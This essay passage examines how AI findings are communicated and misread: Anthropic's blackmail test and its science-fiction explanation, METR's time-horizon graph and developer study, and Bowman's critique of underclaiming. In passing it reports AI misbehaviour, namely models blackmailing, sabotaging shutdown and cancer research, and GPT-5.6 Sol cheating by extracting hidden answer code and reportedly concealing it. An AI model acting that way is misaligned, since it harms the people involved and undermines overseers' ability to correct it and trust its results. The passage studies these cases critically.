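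| Stated confidence | The third of three hypotheses is "largely responsible" | The second of two hypotheses is "largely responsible" | "We believe" |
| Anthropic's own training | Almost all of it was chat, without the use of software tools | The same | It "wasn't making it worse", but it wasn't making it better |

The biggest change was in emphasis. The technical post's main finding is that Anthropic's safety training had not covered this kind of situation. It brings in science fiction later, as the likely origin of what the model did without such training. The statement on X reverses this order, calling internet text the "original source" and giving Anthropic's training only a passive role. Its claim that the training "wasn't making it better" is also slightly inaccurate, because when Anthropic reran a smaller version of the training, misbehaviour decreased a little and then levelled off.

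The description of the text also became broader. "Science fiction stories" would not normally include an essay arguing that AI could kill everyone, but "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" easily could. The technical post attributes the model's *expectations* about AIs to fiction, while the statement on X attributes the *behaviour* itself to internet text. Every version is hedged, since "We believe" is about as cautious as "most likely".

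None of the versions included direct evidence about where the expectations came from. Kutasov and colleagues found that in a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suggest that the model then detaches from the character it learned in safety training and treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. This is close to the "Chekhov's gun" caveat at the end of the 2025 report, which suggests that the caveat should have been more prominent.

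The researchers also trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well. Misbehaviour fell even though the stories were not about blackmail. When they combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This shows that stories about good AIs can reduce misbehaviour, but not that stories about bad AIs caused it. To test that, Anthropic would have had to retrain the model without the science fiction, much as Tice and colleagues had trained far smaller models without most text about AI.

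Anthropic could have avoided most of these problems by writing, "Our safety training did not cover this situation, so Claude probably fell back on how science fiction portrays AI." That sentence is 19 words, one fewer than the one Anthropic posted about internet text, and it would have been much harder to use against people who warn about AI.

### What the press kept and dropped

Headline writers mostly removed the uncertainty. Leistner (2026) wrote for Euronews that Anthropic thought it had found the reason, and quoted its "We believe" statement in full. But her headline, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, presented the belief as a fact stated by Anthropic. TechCrunch did much the same, and Slashdot reused its headline as *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, again with the hedged quotation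 underneath.

Some outlets went back to the longer versions. Leistner's phrase "fictional stories" is closer to the technical post than to the wording on X. The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) is blunt, but the article distinguishes the technical post from the public one and the thread, and keeps "most likely". IFLScience kept "hypothesized" and reported the finding about names, but it wrote "a bit" more blackmail where the researchers had written "significantly higher".

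Other reports described Anthropic as blaming a wider group. Thubron (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*, summed up the explanation as "so it's our fault", and Futurism took Anthropic to be blaming humanity's journalism, speculation, fiction and social media posts. These readings are unfair to the technical post but fairly natural for the statement on X. Anthropic had left the gap in safety training out of the main sentence of that statement, so a reporter who started there had no particular reason to mention it.

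Some news coverage also left out a limit on the remedy. Anthropic said that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on the blackmail test, but it warned in both posts that its tests could not rule out dangerous behaviour elsewhere. Thubron and The Indian Express reported that the company had "completely eliminated" the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios built much like the test, so its perfect score is weaker evidence of generally good conduct than the scores of later models, which did not have that training.

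### Musk's reply and the serious version

On 9 May, Elon Musk replied to Anthropic on X, "So it was Yud's fault?" with a laughing emoji. "Yud" is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Musk, who had given similar warnings for years before he founded the AI company xAI, added, "Maybe me too." Rogelberg treated the second remark as an admission and looked through Musk's past statements for what he might have meant, while noting that he had given no specifics. The emoji suggests that Musk was joking.

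The joke works only with the wording on X, "Internet text that portrays AI as evil," which brings Yudkowsky to mind even though he usually argues that an AI could be deadly without being evil. A reader told that Claude "most likely" picked up its expectations from science fiction would not think first of him, because he is best known for arguing that the danger from AI is real.

The Indian Express made the same connection seriously. Its article opens, "AI doomerism is not just making humans spiral", and says that narratives about AI as an existential risk could trigger extreme reactions from the models. Anthropic reports no test of such narratives in either of its posts. The researchers did not compare warnings with novels or film scripts, and the stories they added were about AIs behaving well. However, the newspaper also gives a fairly full account of what was missing from Anthropic's safety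 training, and it doesn't ask anybody to stop writing about the risks.

People who write such warnings could already answer their critics with the AI Futures Project's argument that developers should clean their data and add better examples. Anthropic's remedy supports this argument, because the company improved its models by changing their training, partly with additional stories, and did not need anyone to stop writing warnings. Critics could still say that the warnings had created extra work for Anthropic, but that is a much smaller complaint, and it would need evidence that the warnings, rather than *2001* and its many imitators, had made the work necessary.

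The cudgel that Kokotajlo predicted did appear, once as a joke and once as the opening of a news story. But both concerned Anthropic's statement, not Turner's essay, so they don't show whether Turner's disclaimer worked. The statement, posted on X, had no comparable disclaimer to test. The episode gives some support to Kokotajlo's judgment that the misreading was foreseeable. It also suggests that the wording of the main claim mattered, since the misreading followed the one version that named a broad class of text as the source.

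### Asking for evidence that matches the claim

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues at ETH Zurich proposed a more general remedy in *Position* (2026). They examine research that describes AI failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation. They argue that many such studies need stronger evidence for what they claim, and they distinguish three kinds.

Behavioural evidence shows how often a model does something in a stated setting, using a stated scoring method. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour consistently causes harm in a plausible real setting, even when the details vary. Causal evidence shows why the behaviour happens. To get it, researchers must change the suspected cause and rule out other explanations. A study can supply causal evidence for a narrow claim without supplying functional evidence.

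In one of their examples, models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Researchers had interpreted this as self-preservation, but a later investigation traced much of the sabotage to ambiguous instructions and the models' incentive to finish their task. Scoring can also mislead: when Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers from another kind of misalignment study, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and the cutoff. Anthropic also used a model to classify its blackmail transcripts, although an email that threatens to expose an affair is probably easier to recognise than misalignment in general.

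By this standard the blackmail rates are good behavioural evidence. Comparison with the version that had no threat or conflicting goal even supports the narrow causal claim that these features of the prompt caused the blackmail. It does not establish that the models acted "independently and intentionally", because the test did not distinguish an intention from the completion of a dramatic story. The 2026 claim about internet text is also causal, but Anthropic changed only the supposed remedy, not the supposed cause.

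The strongest objection to such standards is that they could delay action. Companies and governments have often put off regulation by calling for more evidence, as they did with tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues accept this, and say that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring, disclosure and further study, but they reject "describing uncertain evidence as if it were settled". On that view, Anthropic's team was entitled to show policymakers something visceral, provided it also told them how the scenario was built.

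They also don't want researchers to give up human terms, as Costa comes close to doing. They ask researchers to give measurable definitions and to state at the outset which kind of evidence a study offers. An honest reader needs both, so most of this would not count as defensive writing, but it would have made both misuses of the blackmail test harder.

Anthropic's later work has moved a little in this direction. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) reports four further failures, including sabotaged code and help with fraud. When it recalls the original finding, it places the blackmail in "experimental scenarios" in the same sentence, so anyone who quotes the sentence must include that limit or visibly cut it. However, it still calls the victim "a user".

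## METR's time-horizon graph and its developer study

Anthropic could have made its blackmail explanation harder to misuse by rewriting one sentence. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has a harder problem, because people usually cite its best-known result as a number or a picture of a rising line. METR is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models so that the public and policymakers can follow how capable they are becoming. Its chart plots each model by the length of the tasks it can complete. According to the Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and investors study the chart with "Talmudic intensity", and AI companies compete for the highest score.

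METR's researchers have written at length about what their time-horizon graph doesn't show. They also published an experiment on whether AI helps programmers, which appealed to a very different audience, and included a table listing which conclusions the experiment did not support.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025. The paper observed that AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with any single step, so METR graded tasks by how long a skilled person needs to finish them.

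METR's first set contained 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, that took people anywhere from about a second to many hours. The researchers paid specialists to do the tasks and averaged the times when several people finished the same one. They also recorded how often AI models succeeded at each task. Models from early 2025 completed nearly every task that took people less than four minutes, and very few that took more than about four hours.

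For each model, the researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that relates success to the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, k sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon.

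In an invented example, a model attempts 60 tasks with these results:

| Time a person takes | Tasks attempted | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 15 minutes | 15 | 12 | 80% |
| 2 hours 30 minutes | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| 10 hours | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 20 hours | 15 | 3 | 20% |

The curve fits these results exactly when k is 1 and h is five hours. The model therefore has a five-hour horizon, although none of the tasks took a person five hours. Its 80% horizon, which METR also reports for real models, is an hour and a quarter.

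METR plotted the time horizons of successive models against their release dates and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. The chart's vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line.

### What a five-hour horizon does not mean

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. That is how long the tasks would take a person, though it is easily misread as how long Opus 4.5 can work alone. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, explained in a January 2026 note for METR that models usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do.

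The model in the example fails half of five-hour tasks and one in five 75-minute tasks, so its five-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can do any five-hour job. Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the example's curve, the model reaches that rate only on tasks of about six minutes or less. For a real model, the six-minute figure would be a guess, because METR has too few tasks to measure very high reliability. Kwa estimates that to measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

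The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Kwa reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models see poorly, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives a similar example, a set of simple computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds. The best systems then available succeeded a little over 40% of the time, compared with about 73% for people.

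Even within AI research, success on METR's tests doesn't fully carry over to daily work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By then, METR had estimated horizons of around twelve hours or more for several models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at 80% success, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. His comparison mainly counts against using benchmark scores to forecast real work, which Kwa had advised against.

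### Who gains from the misreadings

| What people take the chart to show | Who could use it | What METR measured |
|---|---|---|
| A model can work alone for hours | Companies that sell AI agents | How long people took over tasks that the model completes half the time |
| AI can take over whole departments | Executives who want to cut staff | Success on self-contained tasks, mostly in software |
| Human-level AI or catastrophe is close | Technology enthusiasts and people who warn about AI | A past trend on those tasks |
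| AI becomes twice as good every seven months | Journalists who need a simple sentence | A doubling in the length of tasks |
| The newest model has beaten its rival | AI companies and their investors | Estimates with wide, often overlapping ranges |

Several of these uses are already common. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists cite the chart as evidence that machines will soon match skilled people, while others cite it to argue that disaster is near. It adds that chief executives have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace entire departments. The chart measures neither job losses nor the likelihood of an AI takeover. Kwa warns that even in software, doubling the horizon does not double the work a company can automate, because a model that fails less often may fail in more complicated ways.

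Good-faith readers make some of the same mistakes. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* says many people thought METR was predicting that within five years AI could do anything a person can do remotely in a month, and so could automate much of the economy. METR's prediction was about software tasks. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* attributed to METR the claim that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The article does mention software, but a doubling of the time horizon doesn't mean that AI is twice as good.

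How hard it is to double a time horizon also depends on its starting length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how the time a task takes a human relates to its difficulty for a model. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans about two minutes and those that take thirty, then rose steadily for longer tasks. A model's horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to thirty much more easily than from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

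### Kwa's note and the hype machine

Kwa wrote his January note because he thought many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours, and that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

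Kwa also thought it risky to speculate about horizons of months or years. People usually collaborate on projects of that length, but METR's tasks are self-contained, so a three-year horizon wouldn't show whether a model could do a three-year job alone or only with the feedback a manager would normally give. He still stood by the long-run trend and the paper's extrapolation, in which models reach a horizon of one working month in about 2030.

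In February 2026 Kwa told Grace Huckins, for her MIT Technology Review article *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, that the hype machine would "just strip out all the caveats". Turner gave a similar reason for declining Kokotajlo's disclaimer. Both had written caveats anyway.

METR's explanations did reach some journalists. In its *Progress Report December* (2026), METR praised Huckins's article as "particularly nuanced". The journalist Derek Thompson read METR's explanations, spoke to its employees and wrote an article about myths surrounding the chart, although only paying subscribers could read the full list. For journalists like these, Kwa's note worked as a companion document.

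Other intermediaries dropped the caveats and also misdescribed the graph itself. AInauten's *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, a short digest that shares its title with Huckins's article, complains that nobody reads the footnotes. But it describes METR's most famous output as a bar chart of how many hacking and self-replication tasks a model can solve, which is a different kind of chart.

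Large new scores also attract attention before anyone can explain them. In February 2026, METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the researchers had little evidence of where its ability ended. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's staff warned people on Twitter against relying too heavily on the figure. David Rein of METR insisted they were serious when they called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee found the interval by hovering over the model's dot on METR's website, which someone looking at a screenshot cannot do.

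### Faults in the work

METR had already left out some of the caveats when it publicized the paper. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the technical paper for describing its scope carefully but complained that METR's blog and tweets had dropped the qualifications. On its website, METR proposed measuring AI by the "length of tasks AI agents can complete". The summary there did not give the 50% success rate, and it mentioned software only in its prediction. METR could have put both limits into the claim itself by writing, "On our software tests, the best model succeeds half the time at tasks that take hired engineers about an hour."

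Marcus and Davis also objected to the measure itself. They argued that someone could probably assemble two sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would get half of each set right. GPT-4 would then have two very different horizons. Kwa's figures for computer use and coffee support this objection, so a horizon means little unless the reader knows which tasks METR used.

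In *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, Nathan Witkin credits METR with being candid about how unrealistic its tasks were. For example, the researchers wrote that their tasks rarely punished a single mistake and involved no other people or agents. They also scored the tasks for "messiness", and no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result.

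Witkin finds METR less candid about the people it timed. Most tasks in the first set came from a collection called HCAST, for which METR recruited 140 engineers, mostly through its employees' professional networks. He calculates that METR ended up with about three successful attempts per task. METR also paid these engineers by the hour, with bonuses for success and for being fastest, so most of them could still earn more by working slowly. In a small check on METR's own code, engineers who already maintained the code finished tasks 5 to 18 times faster than the hired engineers.

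METR had disclosed that last result in an appendix, so Witkin's complaint is partly about placement. Whether the comparison is appropriate also depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who has never seen the code is a reasonable baseline for a company that wants to replace a new contractor, but not for one that wants to replace the person who wrote the code, and calling both "humans" hides this difference.

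Kwa defends the graph by arguing that the trend matters more than any single horizon. If all the human times were three times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. Witkin answers that the errors are probably uneven, because expertise saves more time on long tasks than on short ones. Kwa does concede in his note that, as his colleague Tom Cunningham had pointed out, most of the longer tasks had only estimated times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

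A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes. Opus 4.6, released 35 months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, a 180-fold increase that implies a doubling about every five months. If METR had overstated the 12 hours by a factor of 18, the largest gap in its check, and had not overstated the 4 minutes at all, the increase would be tenfold and the doubling time ten or eleven months. The forecasts would change a great deal, but the horizon would still have risen steeply.

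Witkin goes further and thinks the graph tells us almost nothing of substance. In a reply to a reader on Transformer, he conceded that it might persuade someone who doubted that AI was improving at software engineering at all, but he didn't think any such people were left. The calculation suggests that his judgment of the graph is too harsh. His point about uncertainty is stronger. METR's intervals show how the results would vary with a different sample of tasks but leave out uncertainty about the human times, so even the caveat that METR's staff repeat most often understates the problem.

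METR can warn readers about the human times, but correcting them requires timing more people with more relevant experience. It has already tried to make its tasks more realistic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. However, the human times for the new long tasks are estimates, so the weakness Cunningham identified remains.

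### A table of conclusions the study did not support

In July 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study that people who doubted the value of AI were keen to quote. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI tools.

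The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they expected AI to reduce the time their work took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

METR also paid these programmers by the hour, but that matters much less here than in the time-horizon work. If hourly pay made people work slowly, it should have done so both with and without AI, so the effect would largely cancel out in the comparison.

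The researchers printed a table of four conclusions for which they said they had no evidence, with a reason for each:

| Conclusion the study did not support | Reason |
|---|---|
| AI fails to speed up many or most software developers | These programmers and projects do not represent most software work |
| AI fails to speed up people in other fields | The researchers studied only software development |
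| AI will not soon speed up programmers in this same setting | AI has improved quickly, and its progress is hard to predict |
| Nobody could use existing AI to work faster in this setting | Better prompts, tools or training might have helped |

These are disclaimers in the strict sense, and none is a claim that the conclusion is false. Turner and Kokotajlo had a lot of trouble with this distinction. Good-faith readers also learn from the reasons, so the table would be useful even if nobody wanted to misuse the study.

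At least two large outlets kept a limit on the finding in their headlines. Reuters wrote "AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds", and TechCrunch wrote that AI coding tools "may not speed up every developer". But the study's title already contains the limits in the Reuters headline, so the table may not be why Reuters kept them. People who repeated the result as "AI makes developers 19% slower" drew the first conclusion in the table, which they could do without opening the paper.

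METR's later work supports the third row. By February 2026, it reported in its progress report that newer AI tools did speed developers up. It could no longer measure by how much, because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks when they expected AI to help a lot. The trial therefore missed much of the work on which AI saved the most time. Many developers also ran several AI agents at once, so time per task no longer measured how much they got done.

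The study made METR wary of people's own estimates. When Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls in October 2026 that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, METR treated their answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and reported that it had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup (METR, 2026). Cheating meant exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how the researchers treated these attempts.

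| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR said it did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Based on other test scores and the long-term trend, it still judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research.

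The press conveyed METR's refusal well. R&D World quoted METR's sentence about robustness. eWEEK put the problem in its headline, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), and explained that a time horizon is not continuous running time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the result to a scale that reads 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots. Even so, Transformer used the lowest value to rank the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, though METR's figures are too uncertain to support that ranking.

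The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* also reported that the values were unreliable, but called the cheating the key finding. It said the model had tried to hide its cheating during testing. METR had mentioned concealment among behaviours it noted from its own observations and incidents OpenAI had shared, but had not said that the model hid its cheating on these tests. METR's refusal protected the horizon figure but not its remark about concealment.

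Five months later, METR did give a central estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The assessment opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Infobae reported the range and the redactions in its article, but its headline said only that Anthropic's models were advancing at double the speed.

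This fits the idea that news coverage is more likely to repeat a refusal to settle on one number than a caveat beside a number, since a headline writer can drop a range more easily than choose among 11, 71 and 270 hours. But a handful of articles is weak evidence, and most of those about GPT-5.6 Sol came from specialist outlets. The cheating also gave reporters a better story than any horizon would have. They might have covered a model that scored 11.3 hours without cheating the same way they covered Opus 4.6.

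METR's refusal was also hardly defensive, because any expert would have needed to know that the test had failed. A footnote in the same report is a clearer example of defensive writing. In it, METR says it expects "some readers will want us to note" that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information, and adds that nobody should treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR wrote this with particular critics in mind, but other readers can also use it to judge how far to trust the report.

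Kwa and his colleagues believed they had measured a real trend. Withholding the numbers to protect the original chart from misuse would have kept that finding from the policymakers METR works for.

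## Researchers who understated what language models could do

METR's staff worried mostly about people who read too much into a rising line. Samuel Bowman of New York University had warned about the opposite mistake in his own field, natural language processing (NLP), which builds software to handle human language. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) argued that researchers who wanted to resist commercial hype had begun to make false claims about how little the technology could do. The final version came out in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The models Bowman discussed are now far out of date, but his examples still show how researchers can turn a true result into a false statement.

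### Old failures cited as current ones

In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested programs that answer questions about a short passage. They wrote an algorithm that added a misleading sentence to each passage in a standard test called SQuAD. The extra sentence didn't fool people, but the programs' scores collapsed. Bowman compares the best program in that study with two that came out soon afterwards:

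| Program | Year | Standard test | Altered test, harder version | Altered test, easier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

ReasoNet learned the task from scratch. BERT and XLNet were first pretrained on ordinary text, and by 2019 this had cut errors on the altered tests by about half.

In an award-winning 2020 paper, Tal Linzen cited Jia and Liang as evidence that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably on examples unlike their training data. He did not mention that the systems Jia and Liang had tested were three years old and predated pretraining. Bowman found similar statements in other highly cited papers.

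The citation misled readers mainly about the size of the problem. The misleading sentence still lowered XLNet's score on the harder test by 20 points, so Linzen could have made a milder claim using newer results. But the 2017 study could not show that the weakness was a lasting feature of neural networks, and two years of progress suggested that much of it was temporary.

Even careful research can understate what language models can do, because finding a model's failures takes time. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about its weaknesses was nearly three years. Someone who read widely would therefore have compared the latest successes with the failures of models released several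 years earlier.

Sometimes researchers could easily have avoided understating what models could do. On one small test of common sense, which asks what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance. DeBERTa, a newer model that researchers could have run with almost the same code, scored 96%.

### Tests built from a model's mistakes

Bowman's next example concerns adversarially collected test sets. To create one, researchers ask people to write questions while a model answers them live, and reward the writers when the model gets one wrong. They then build the test from the questions the model failed.

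Suppose a model answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly, and researchers make a test from 200 that it gets wrong. It scores zero on that test. A close copy of the model, which makes most of the same mistakes, might score 20%. An older model with a different design is the weakest of the three, answering only 80% of ordinary questions correctly, but it could get the highest score on this test, close to 80%, if its mistakes have little to do with the first model's.

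Yixin Nie and colleagues built a test of this kind in 2020 to see whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. Other researchers cited the results as evidence that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". The test could show that models sometimes mishandled negation, but not how often they did so in ordinary text, because the people who wrote its questions were looking for ones that models would get wrong. Bowman points out that people disagree about the answers to many such questions, so someone could build a test on which a careful human scored zero.

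In a talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman said that such test sets could not fairly rank models. He still recommended collecting examples adversarially for training data and for studying how models fail.

### An argument about meaning

Researchers also misused a theoretical claim. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, which they defined as a relation between language and something outside it. Bowman accepts the argument under that definition, but says it does not predict how well a system will do at tasks that involve only text. A program could translate a novel very well and still have no access to meaning in this sense.

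Others cited the paper as though Bender and Koller had measured something. One group used it to support the claim that successful models were merely better at exploiting biased patterns. Another cited it to justify a new training technique, even though that technique also used only text and so could not have solved the problem Bender and Koller described.

### Three harms

Bowman thought underclaiming would damage the field's credibility, because funders and journalists would stop trusting a field that lets misleading claims pass. Researchers who believe outdated reports of failure may also spend their time on problems that others have already solved.

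He also thought it would make present-day harms harder to prevent. For example, a company might use a language model to sort job applications. The model is good at finding qualified people, but it ranks women below equally qualified men. A researcher who wants the company to stop using it tells the manager that language models don't understand language. The manager has seen the software work, so he concludes that the researcher is out of touch and doesn't listen when she brings up the bias.

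Finally, underclaiming could leave people unprepared for more capable systems. Bowman expected NLP to disrupt education, medicine and law over the coming years or decades, and to make surveillance and misinformation more effective. He also summarised arguments that very capable AI could be catastrophic, which he called inconclusive, though he knew of no easy refutation. If the arguments were right, researchers would need to notice dangerous progress early. NLP researchers could also help to correct the arguments if they were wrong, but only by describing existing systems accurately.

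The second harm is the most relevant to defensive writing. Bowman calls the researcher's approach "strategic underclaiming", and the researcher might use it in print as well as in conversation. If she writes "Language models do not understand text", the software company can't use her sentence in its advertising. But the company's lobbyist can quote it to a legislator who is considering rules for AI, as evidence that the technology is too weak to need them. She weakened the claim to keep the marketing department from using it, and that made it misleading. The sentence "The program ranked women below equally qualified men" would have been true and of little use to the marketing department or the lobbyist. Climate scientists, who have faced organised opponents for decades, run a similar risk when they understate their findings.

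### The remedies Bowman proposed

Bowman mainly recommended that researchers and peer reviewers demand as much evidence for negative claims as for positive ones, even when the negative claims sound modest. He also proposed that anyone describing a model's failure on a test should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much less capable than the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to trick it or a similar model.

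Under this rule, Linzen could have written, "In 2017, the best reading programs lost about half their score when researchers added a sentence designed to fool them. Newer programs lose less." This is longer than his version, but his intended readers needed the information.

The rule deliberately applies only to failures. Bowman argues that developers check whether a new model can still do what the previous one did, but nobody tries to preserve the previous model's failures. An old success is therefore more likely to hold for current models than an old failure.

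His other proposals would take more work. He wanted better benchmarks, because so many impressive scores had ended in disappointment that researchers had good reason to distrust new ones. He also wanted software for rerunning an analysis on each new model, and better forecasts of what larger models would be able to do.

### Whether hype explains the examples

When Bowman shared a draft on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one commenter agreed with his criticism of the papers but doubted his explanation. The commenter said that academics underclaim in many fields, including ones with no hype to resist, because they want existing methods to look bad so that their own look better, and because they want to show that they are solving a real problem. The commenter added that academics also cite carelessly, often copying an old description of a result without checking it.

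These reasons fit some of Bowman's examples well. One of the papers that cited Jia and Liang presented a new method to fix the weakness. Its authors were claiming an advance in NLP, so they could hardly have been trying to dampen enthusiasm for the field. Another was a broad review that summarised many results in a line or two each, and its authors probably just repeated what others had written.

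Bowman replied that this sounded right and was close to what he had written in an earlier draft. He had switched to the explanation about hype partly because it was kinder to the researchers he was criticising, who might otherwise stop reading. He added that more and more NLP papers analysed models instead of proposing new ones, so the commenter's first two reasons applied less neatly to them. But he conceded that his framing was "a little bit too charitable", and softening the claim had made it less accurate.

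Nobody in the exchange had data that could settle the question, but researchers could collect some by sorting the papers that cite a result like Jia and Liang's. If professional incentives cause the outdated citations, these should be most common in papers that propose a new method, and similar citations should appear in fields that attract no hype. If researchers are resisting hype, outdated citations should also be common in papers with no method to promote, especially by authors who have criticised hype elsewhere, and should increase after companies make extravagant claims.

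Models improve, so claims that they can't do something go out of date more often than claims that they can. Careless citation alone would therefore produce mostly errors that make models look worse. This means the direction of the errors does not help to decide between these explanations. Someone could test for carelessness by sending authors the newer results before publication. A careless author would probably correct the sentence, but one with a motive for keeping it might resist.

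*NLP research culture* (Reiter, 2026) provides some support for the carelessness explanation. Reiter complains that the field still doesn't prioritise rigour, and that researchers keep using obsolete benchmarks because they are standard. But this is one researcher's judgment of a whole field, and it doesn't show why any particular author made a mistake.

If the commenter is right, most of Bowman's examples were not defensive writing. The strategic underclaiming he describes is defensive by definition, but he presents it as a temptation researchers may feel and does not document a case.

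### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a negative result from Apple reached a far larger audience than any Bowman had discussed. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. They compared some of these models with ordinary versions of the same models.

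One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. In another puzzle, pairs of actors and agents had to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor could be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent was there too. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each level of difficulty, and a program checked every move.

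On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models were ahead on moderately hard puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on the hardest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. They also wrote out less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, and they did no better when the researchers gave them the solution method.

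Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". In a limitations section after the conclusion, they described their test puzzles as "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

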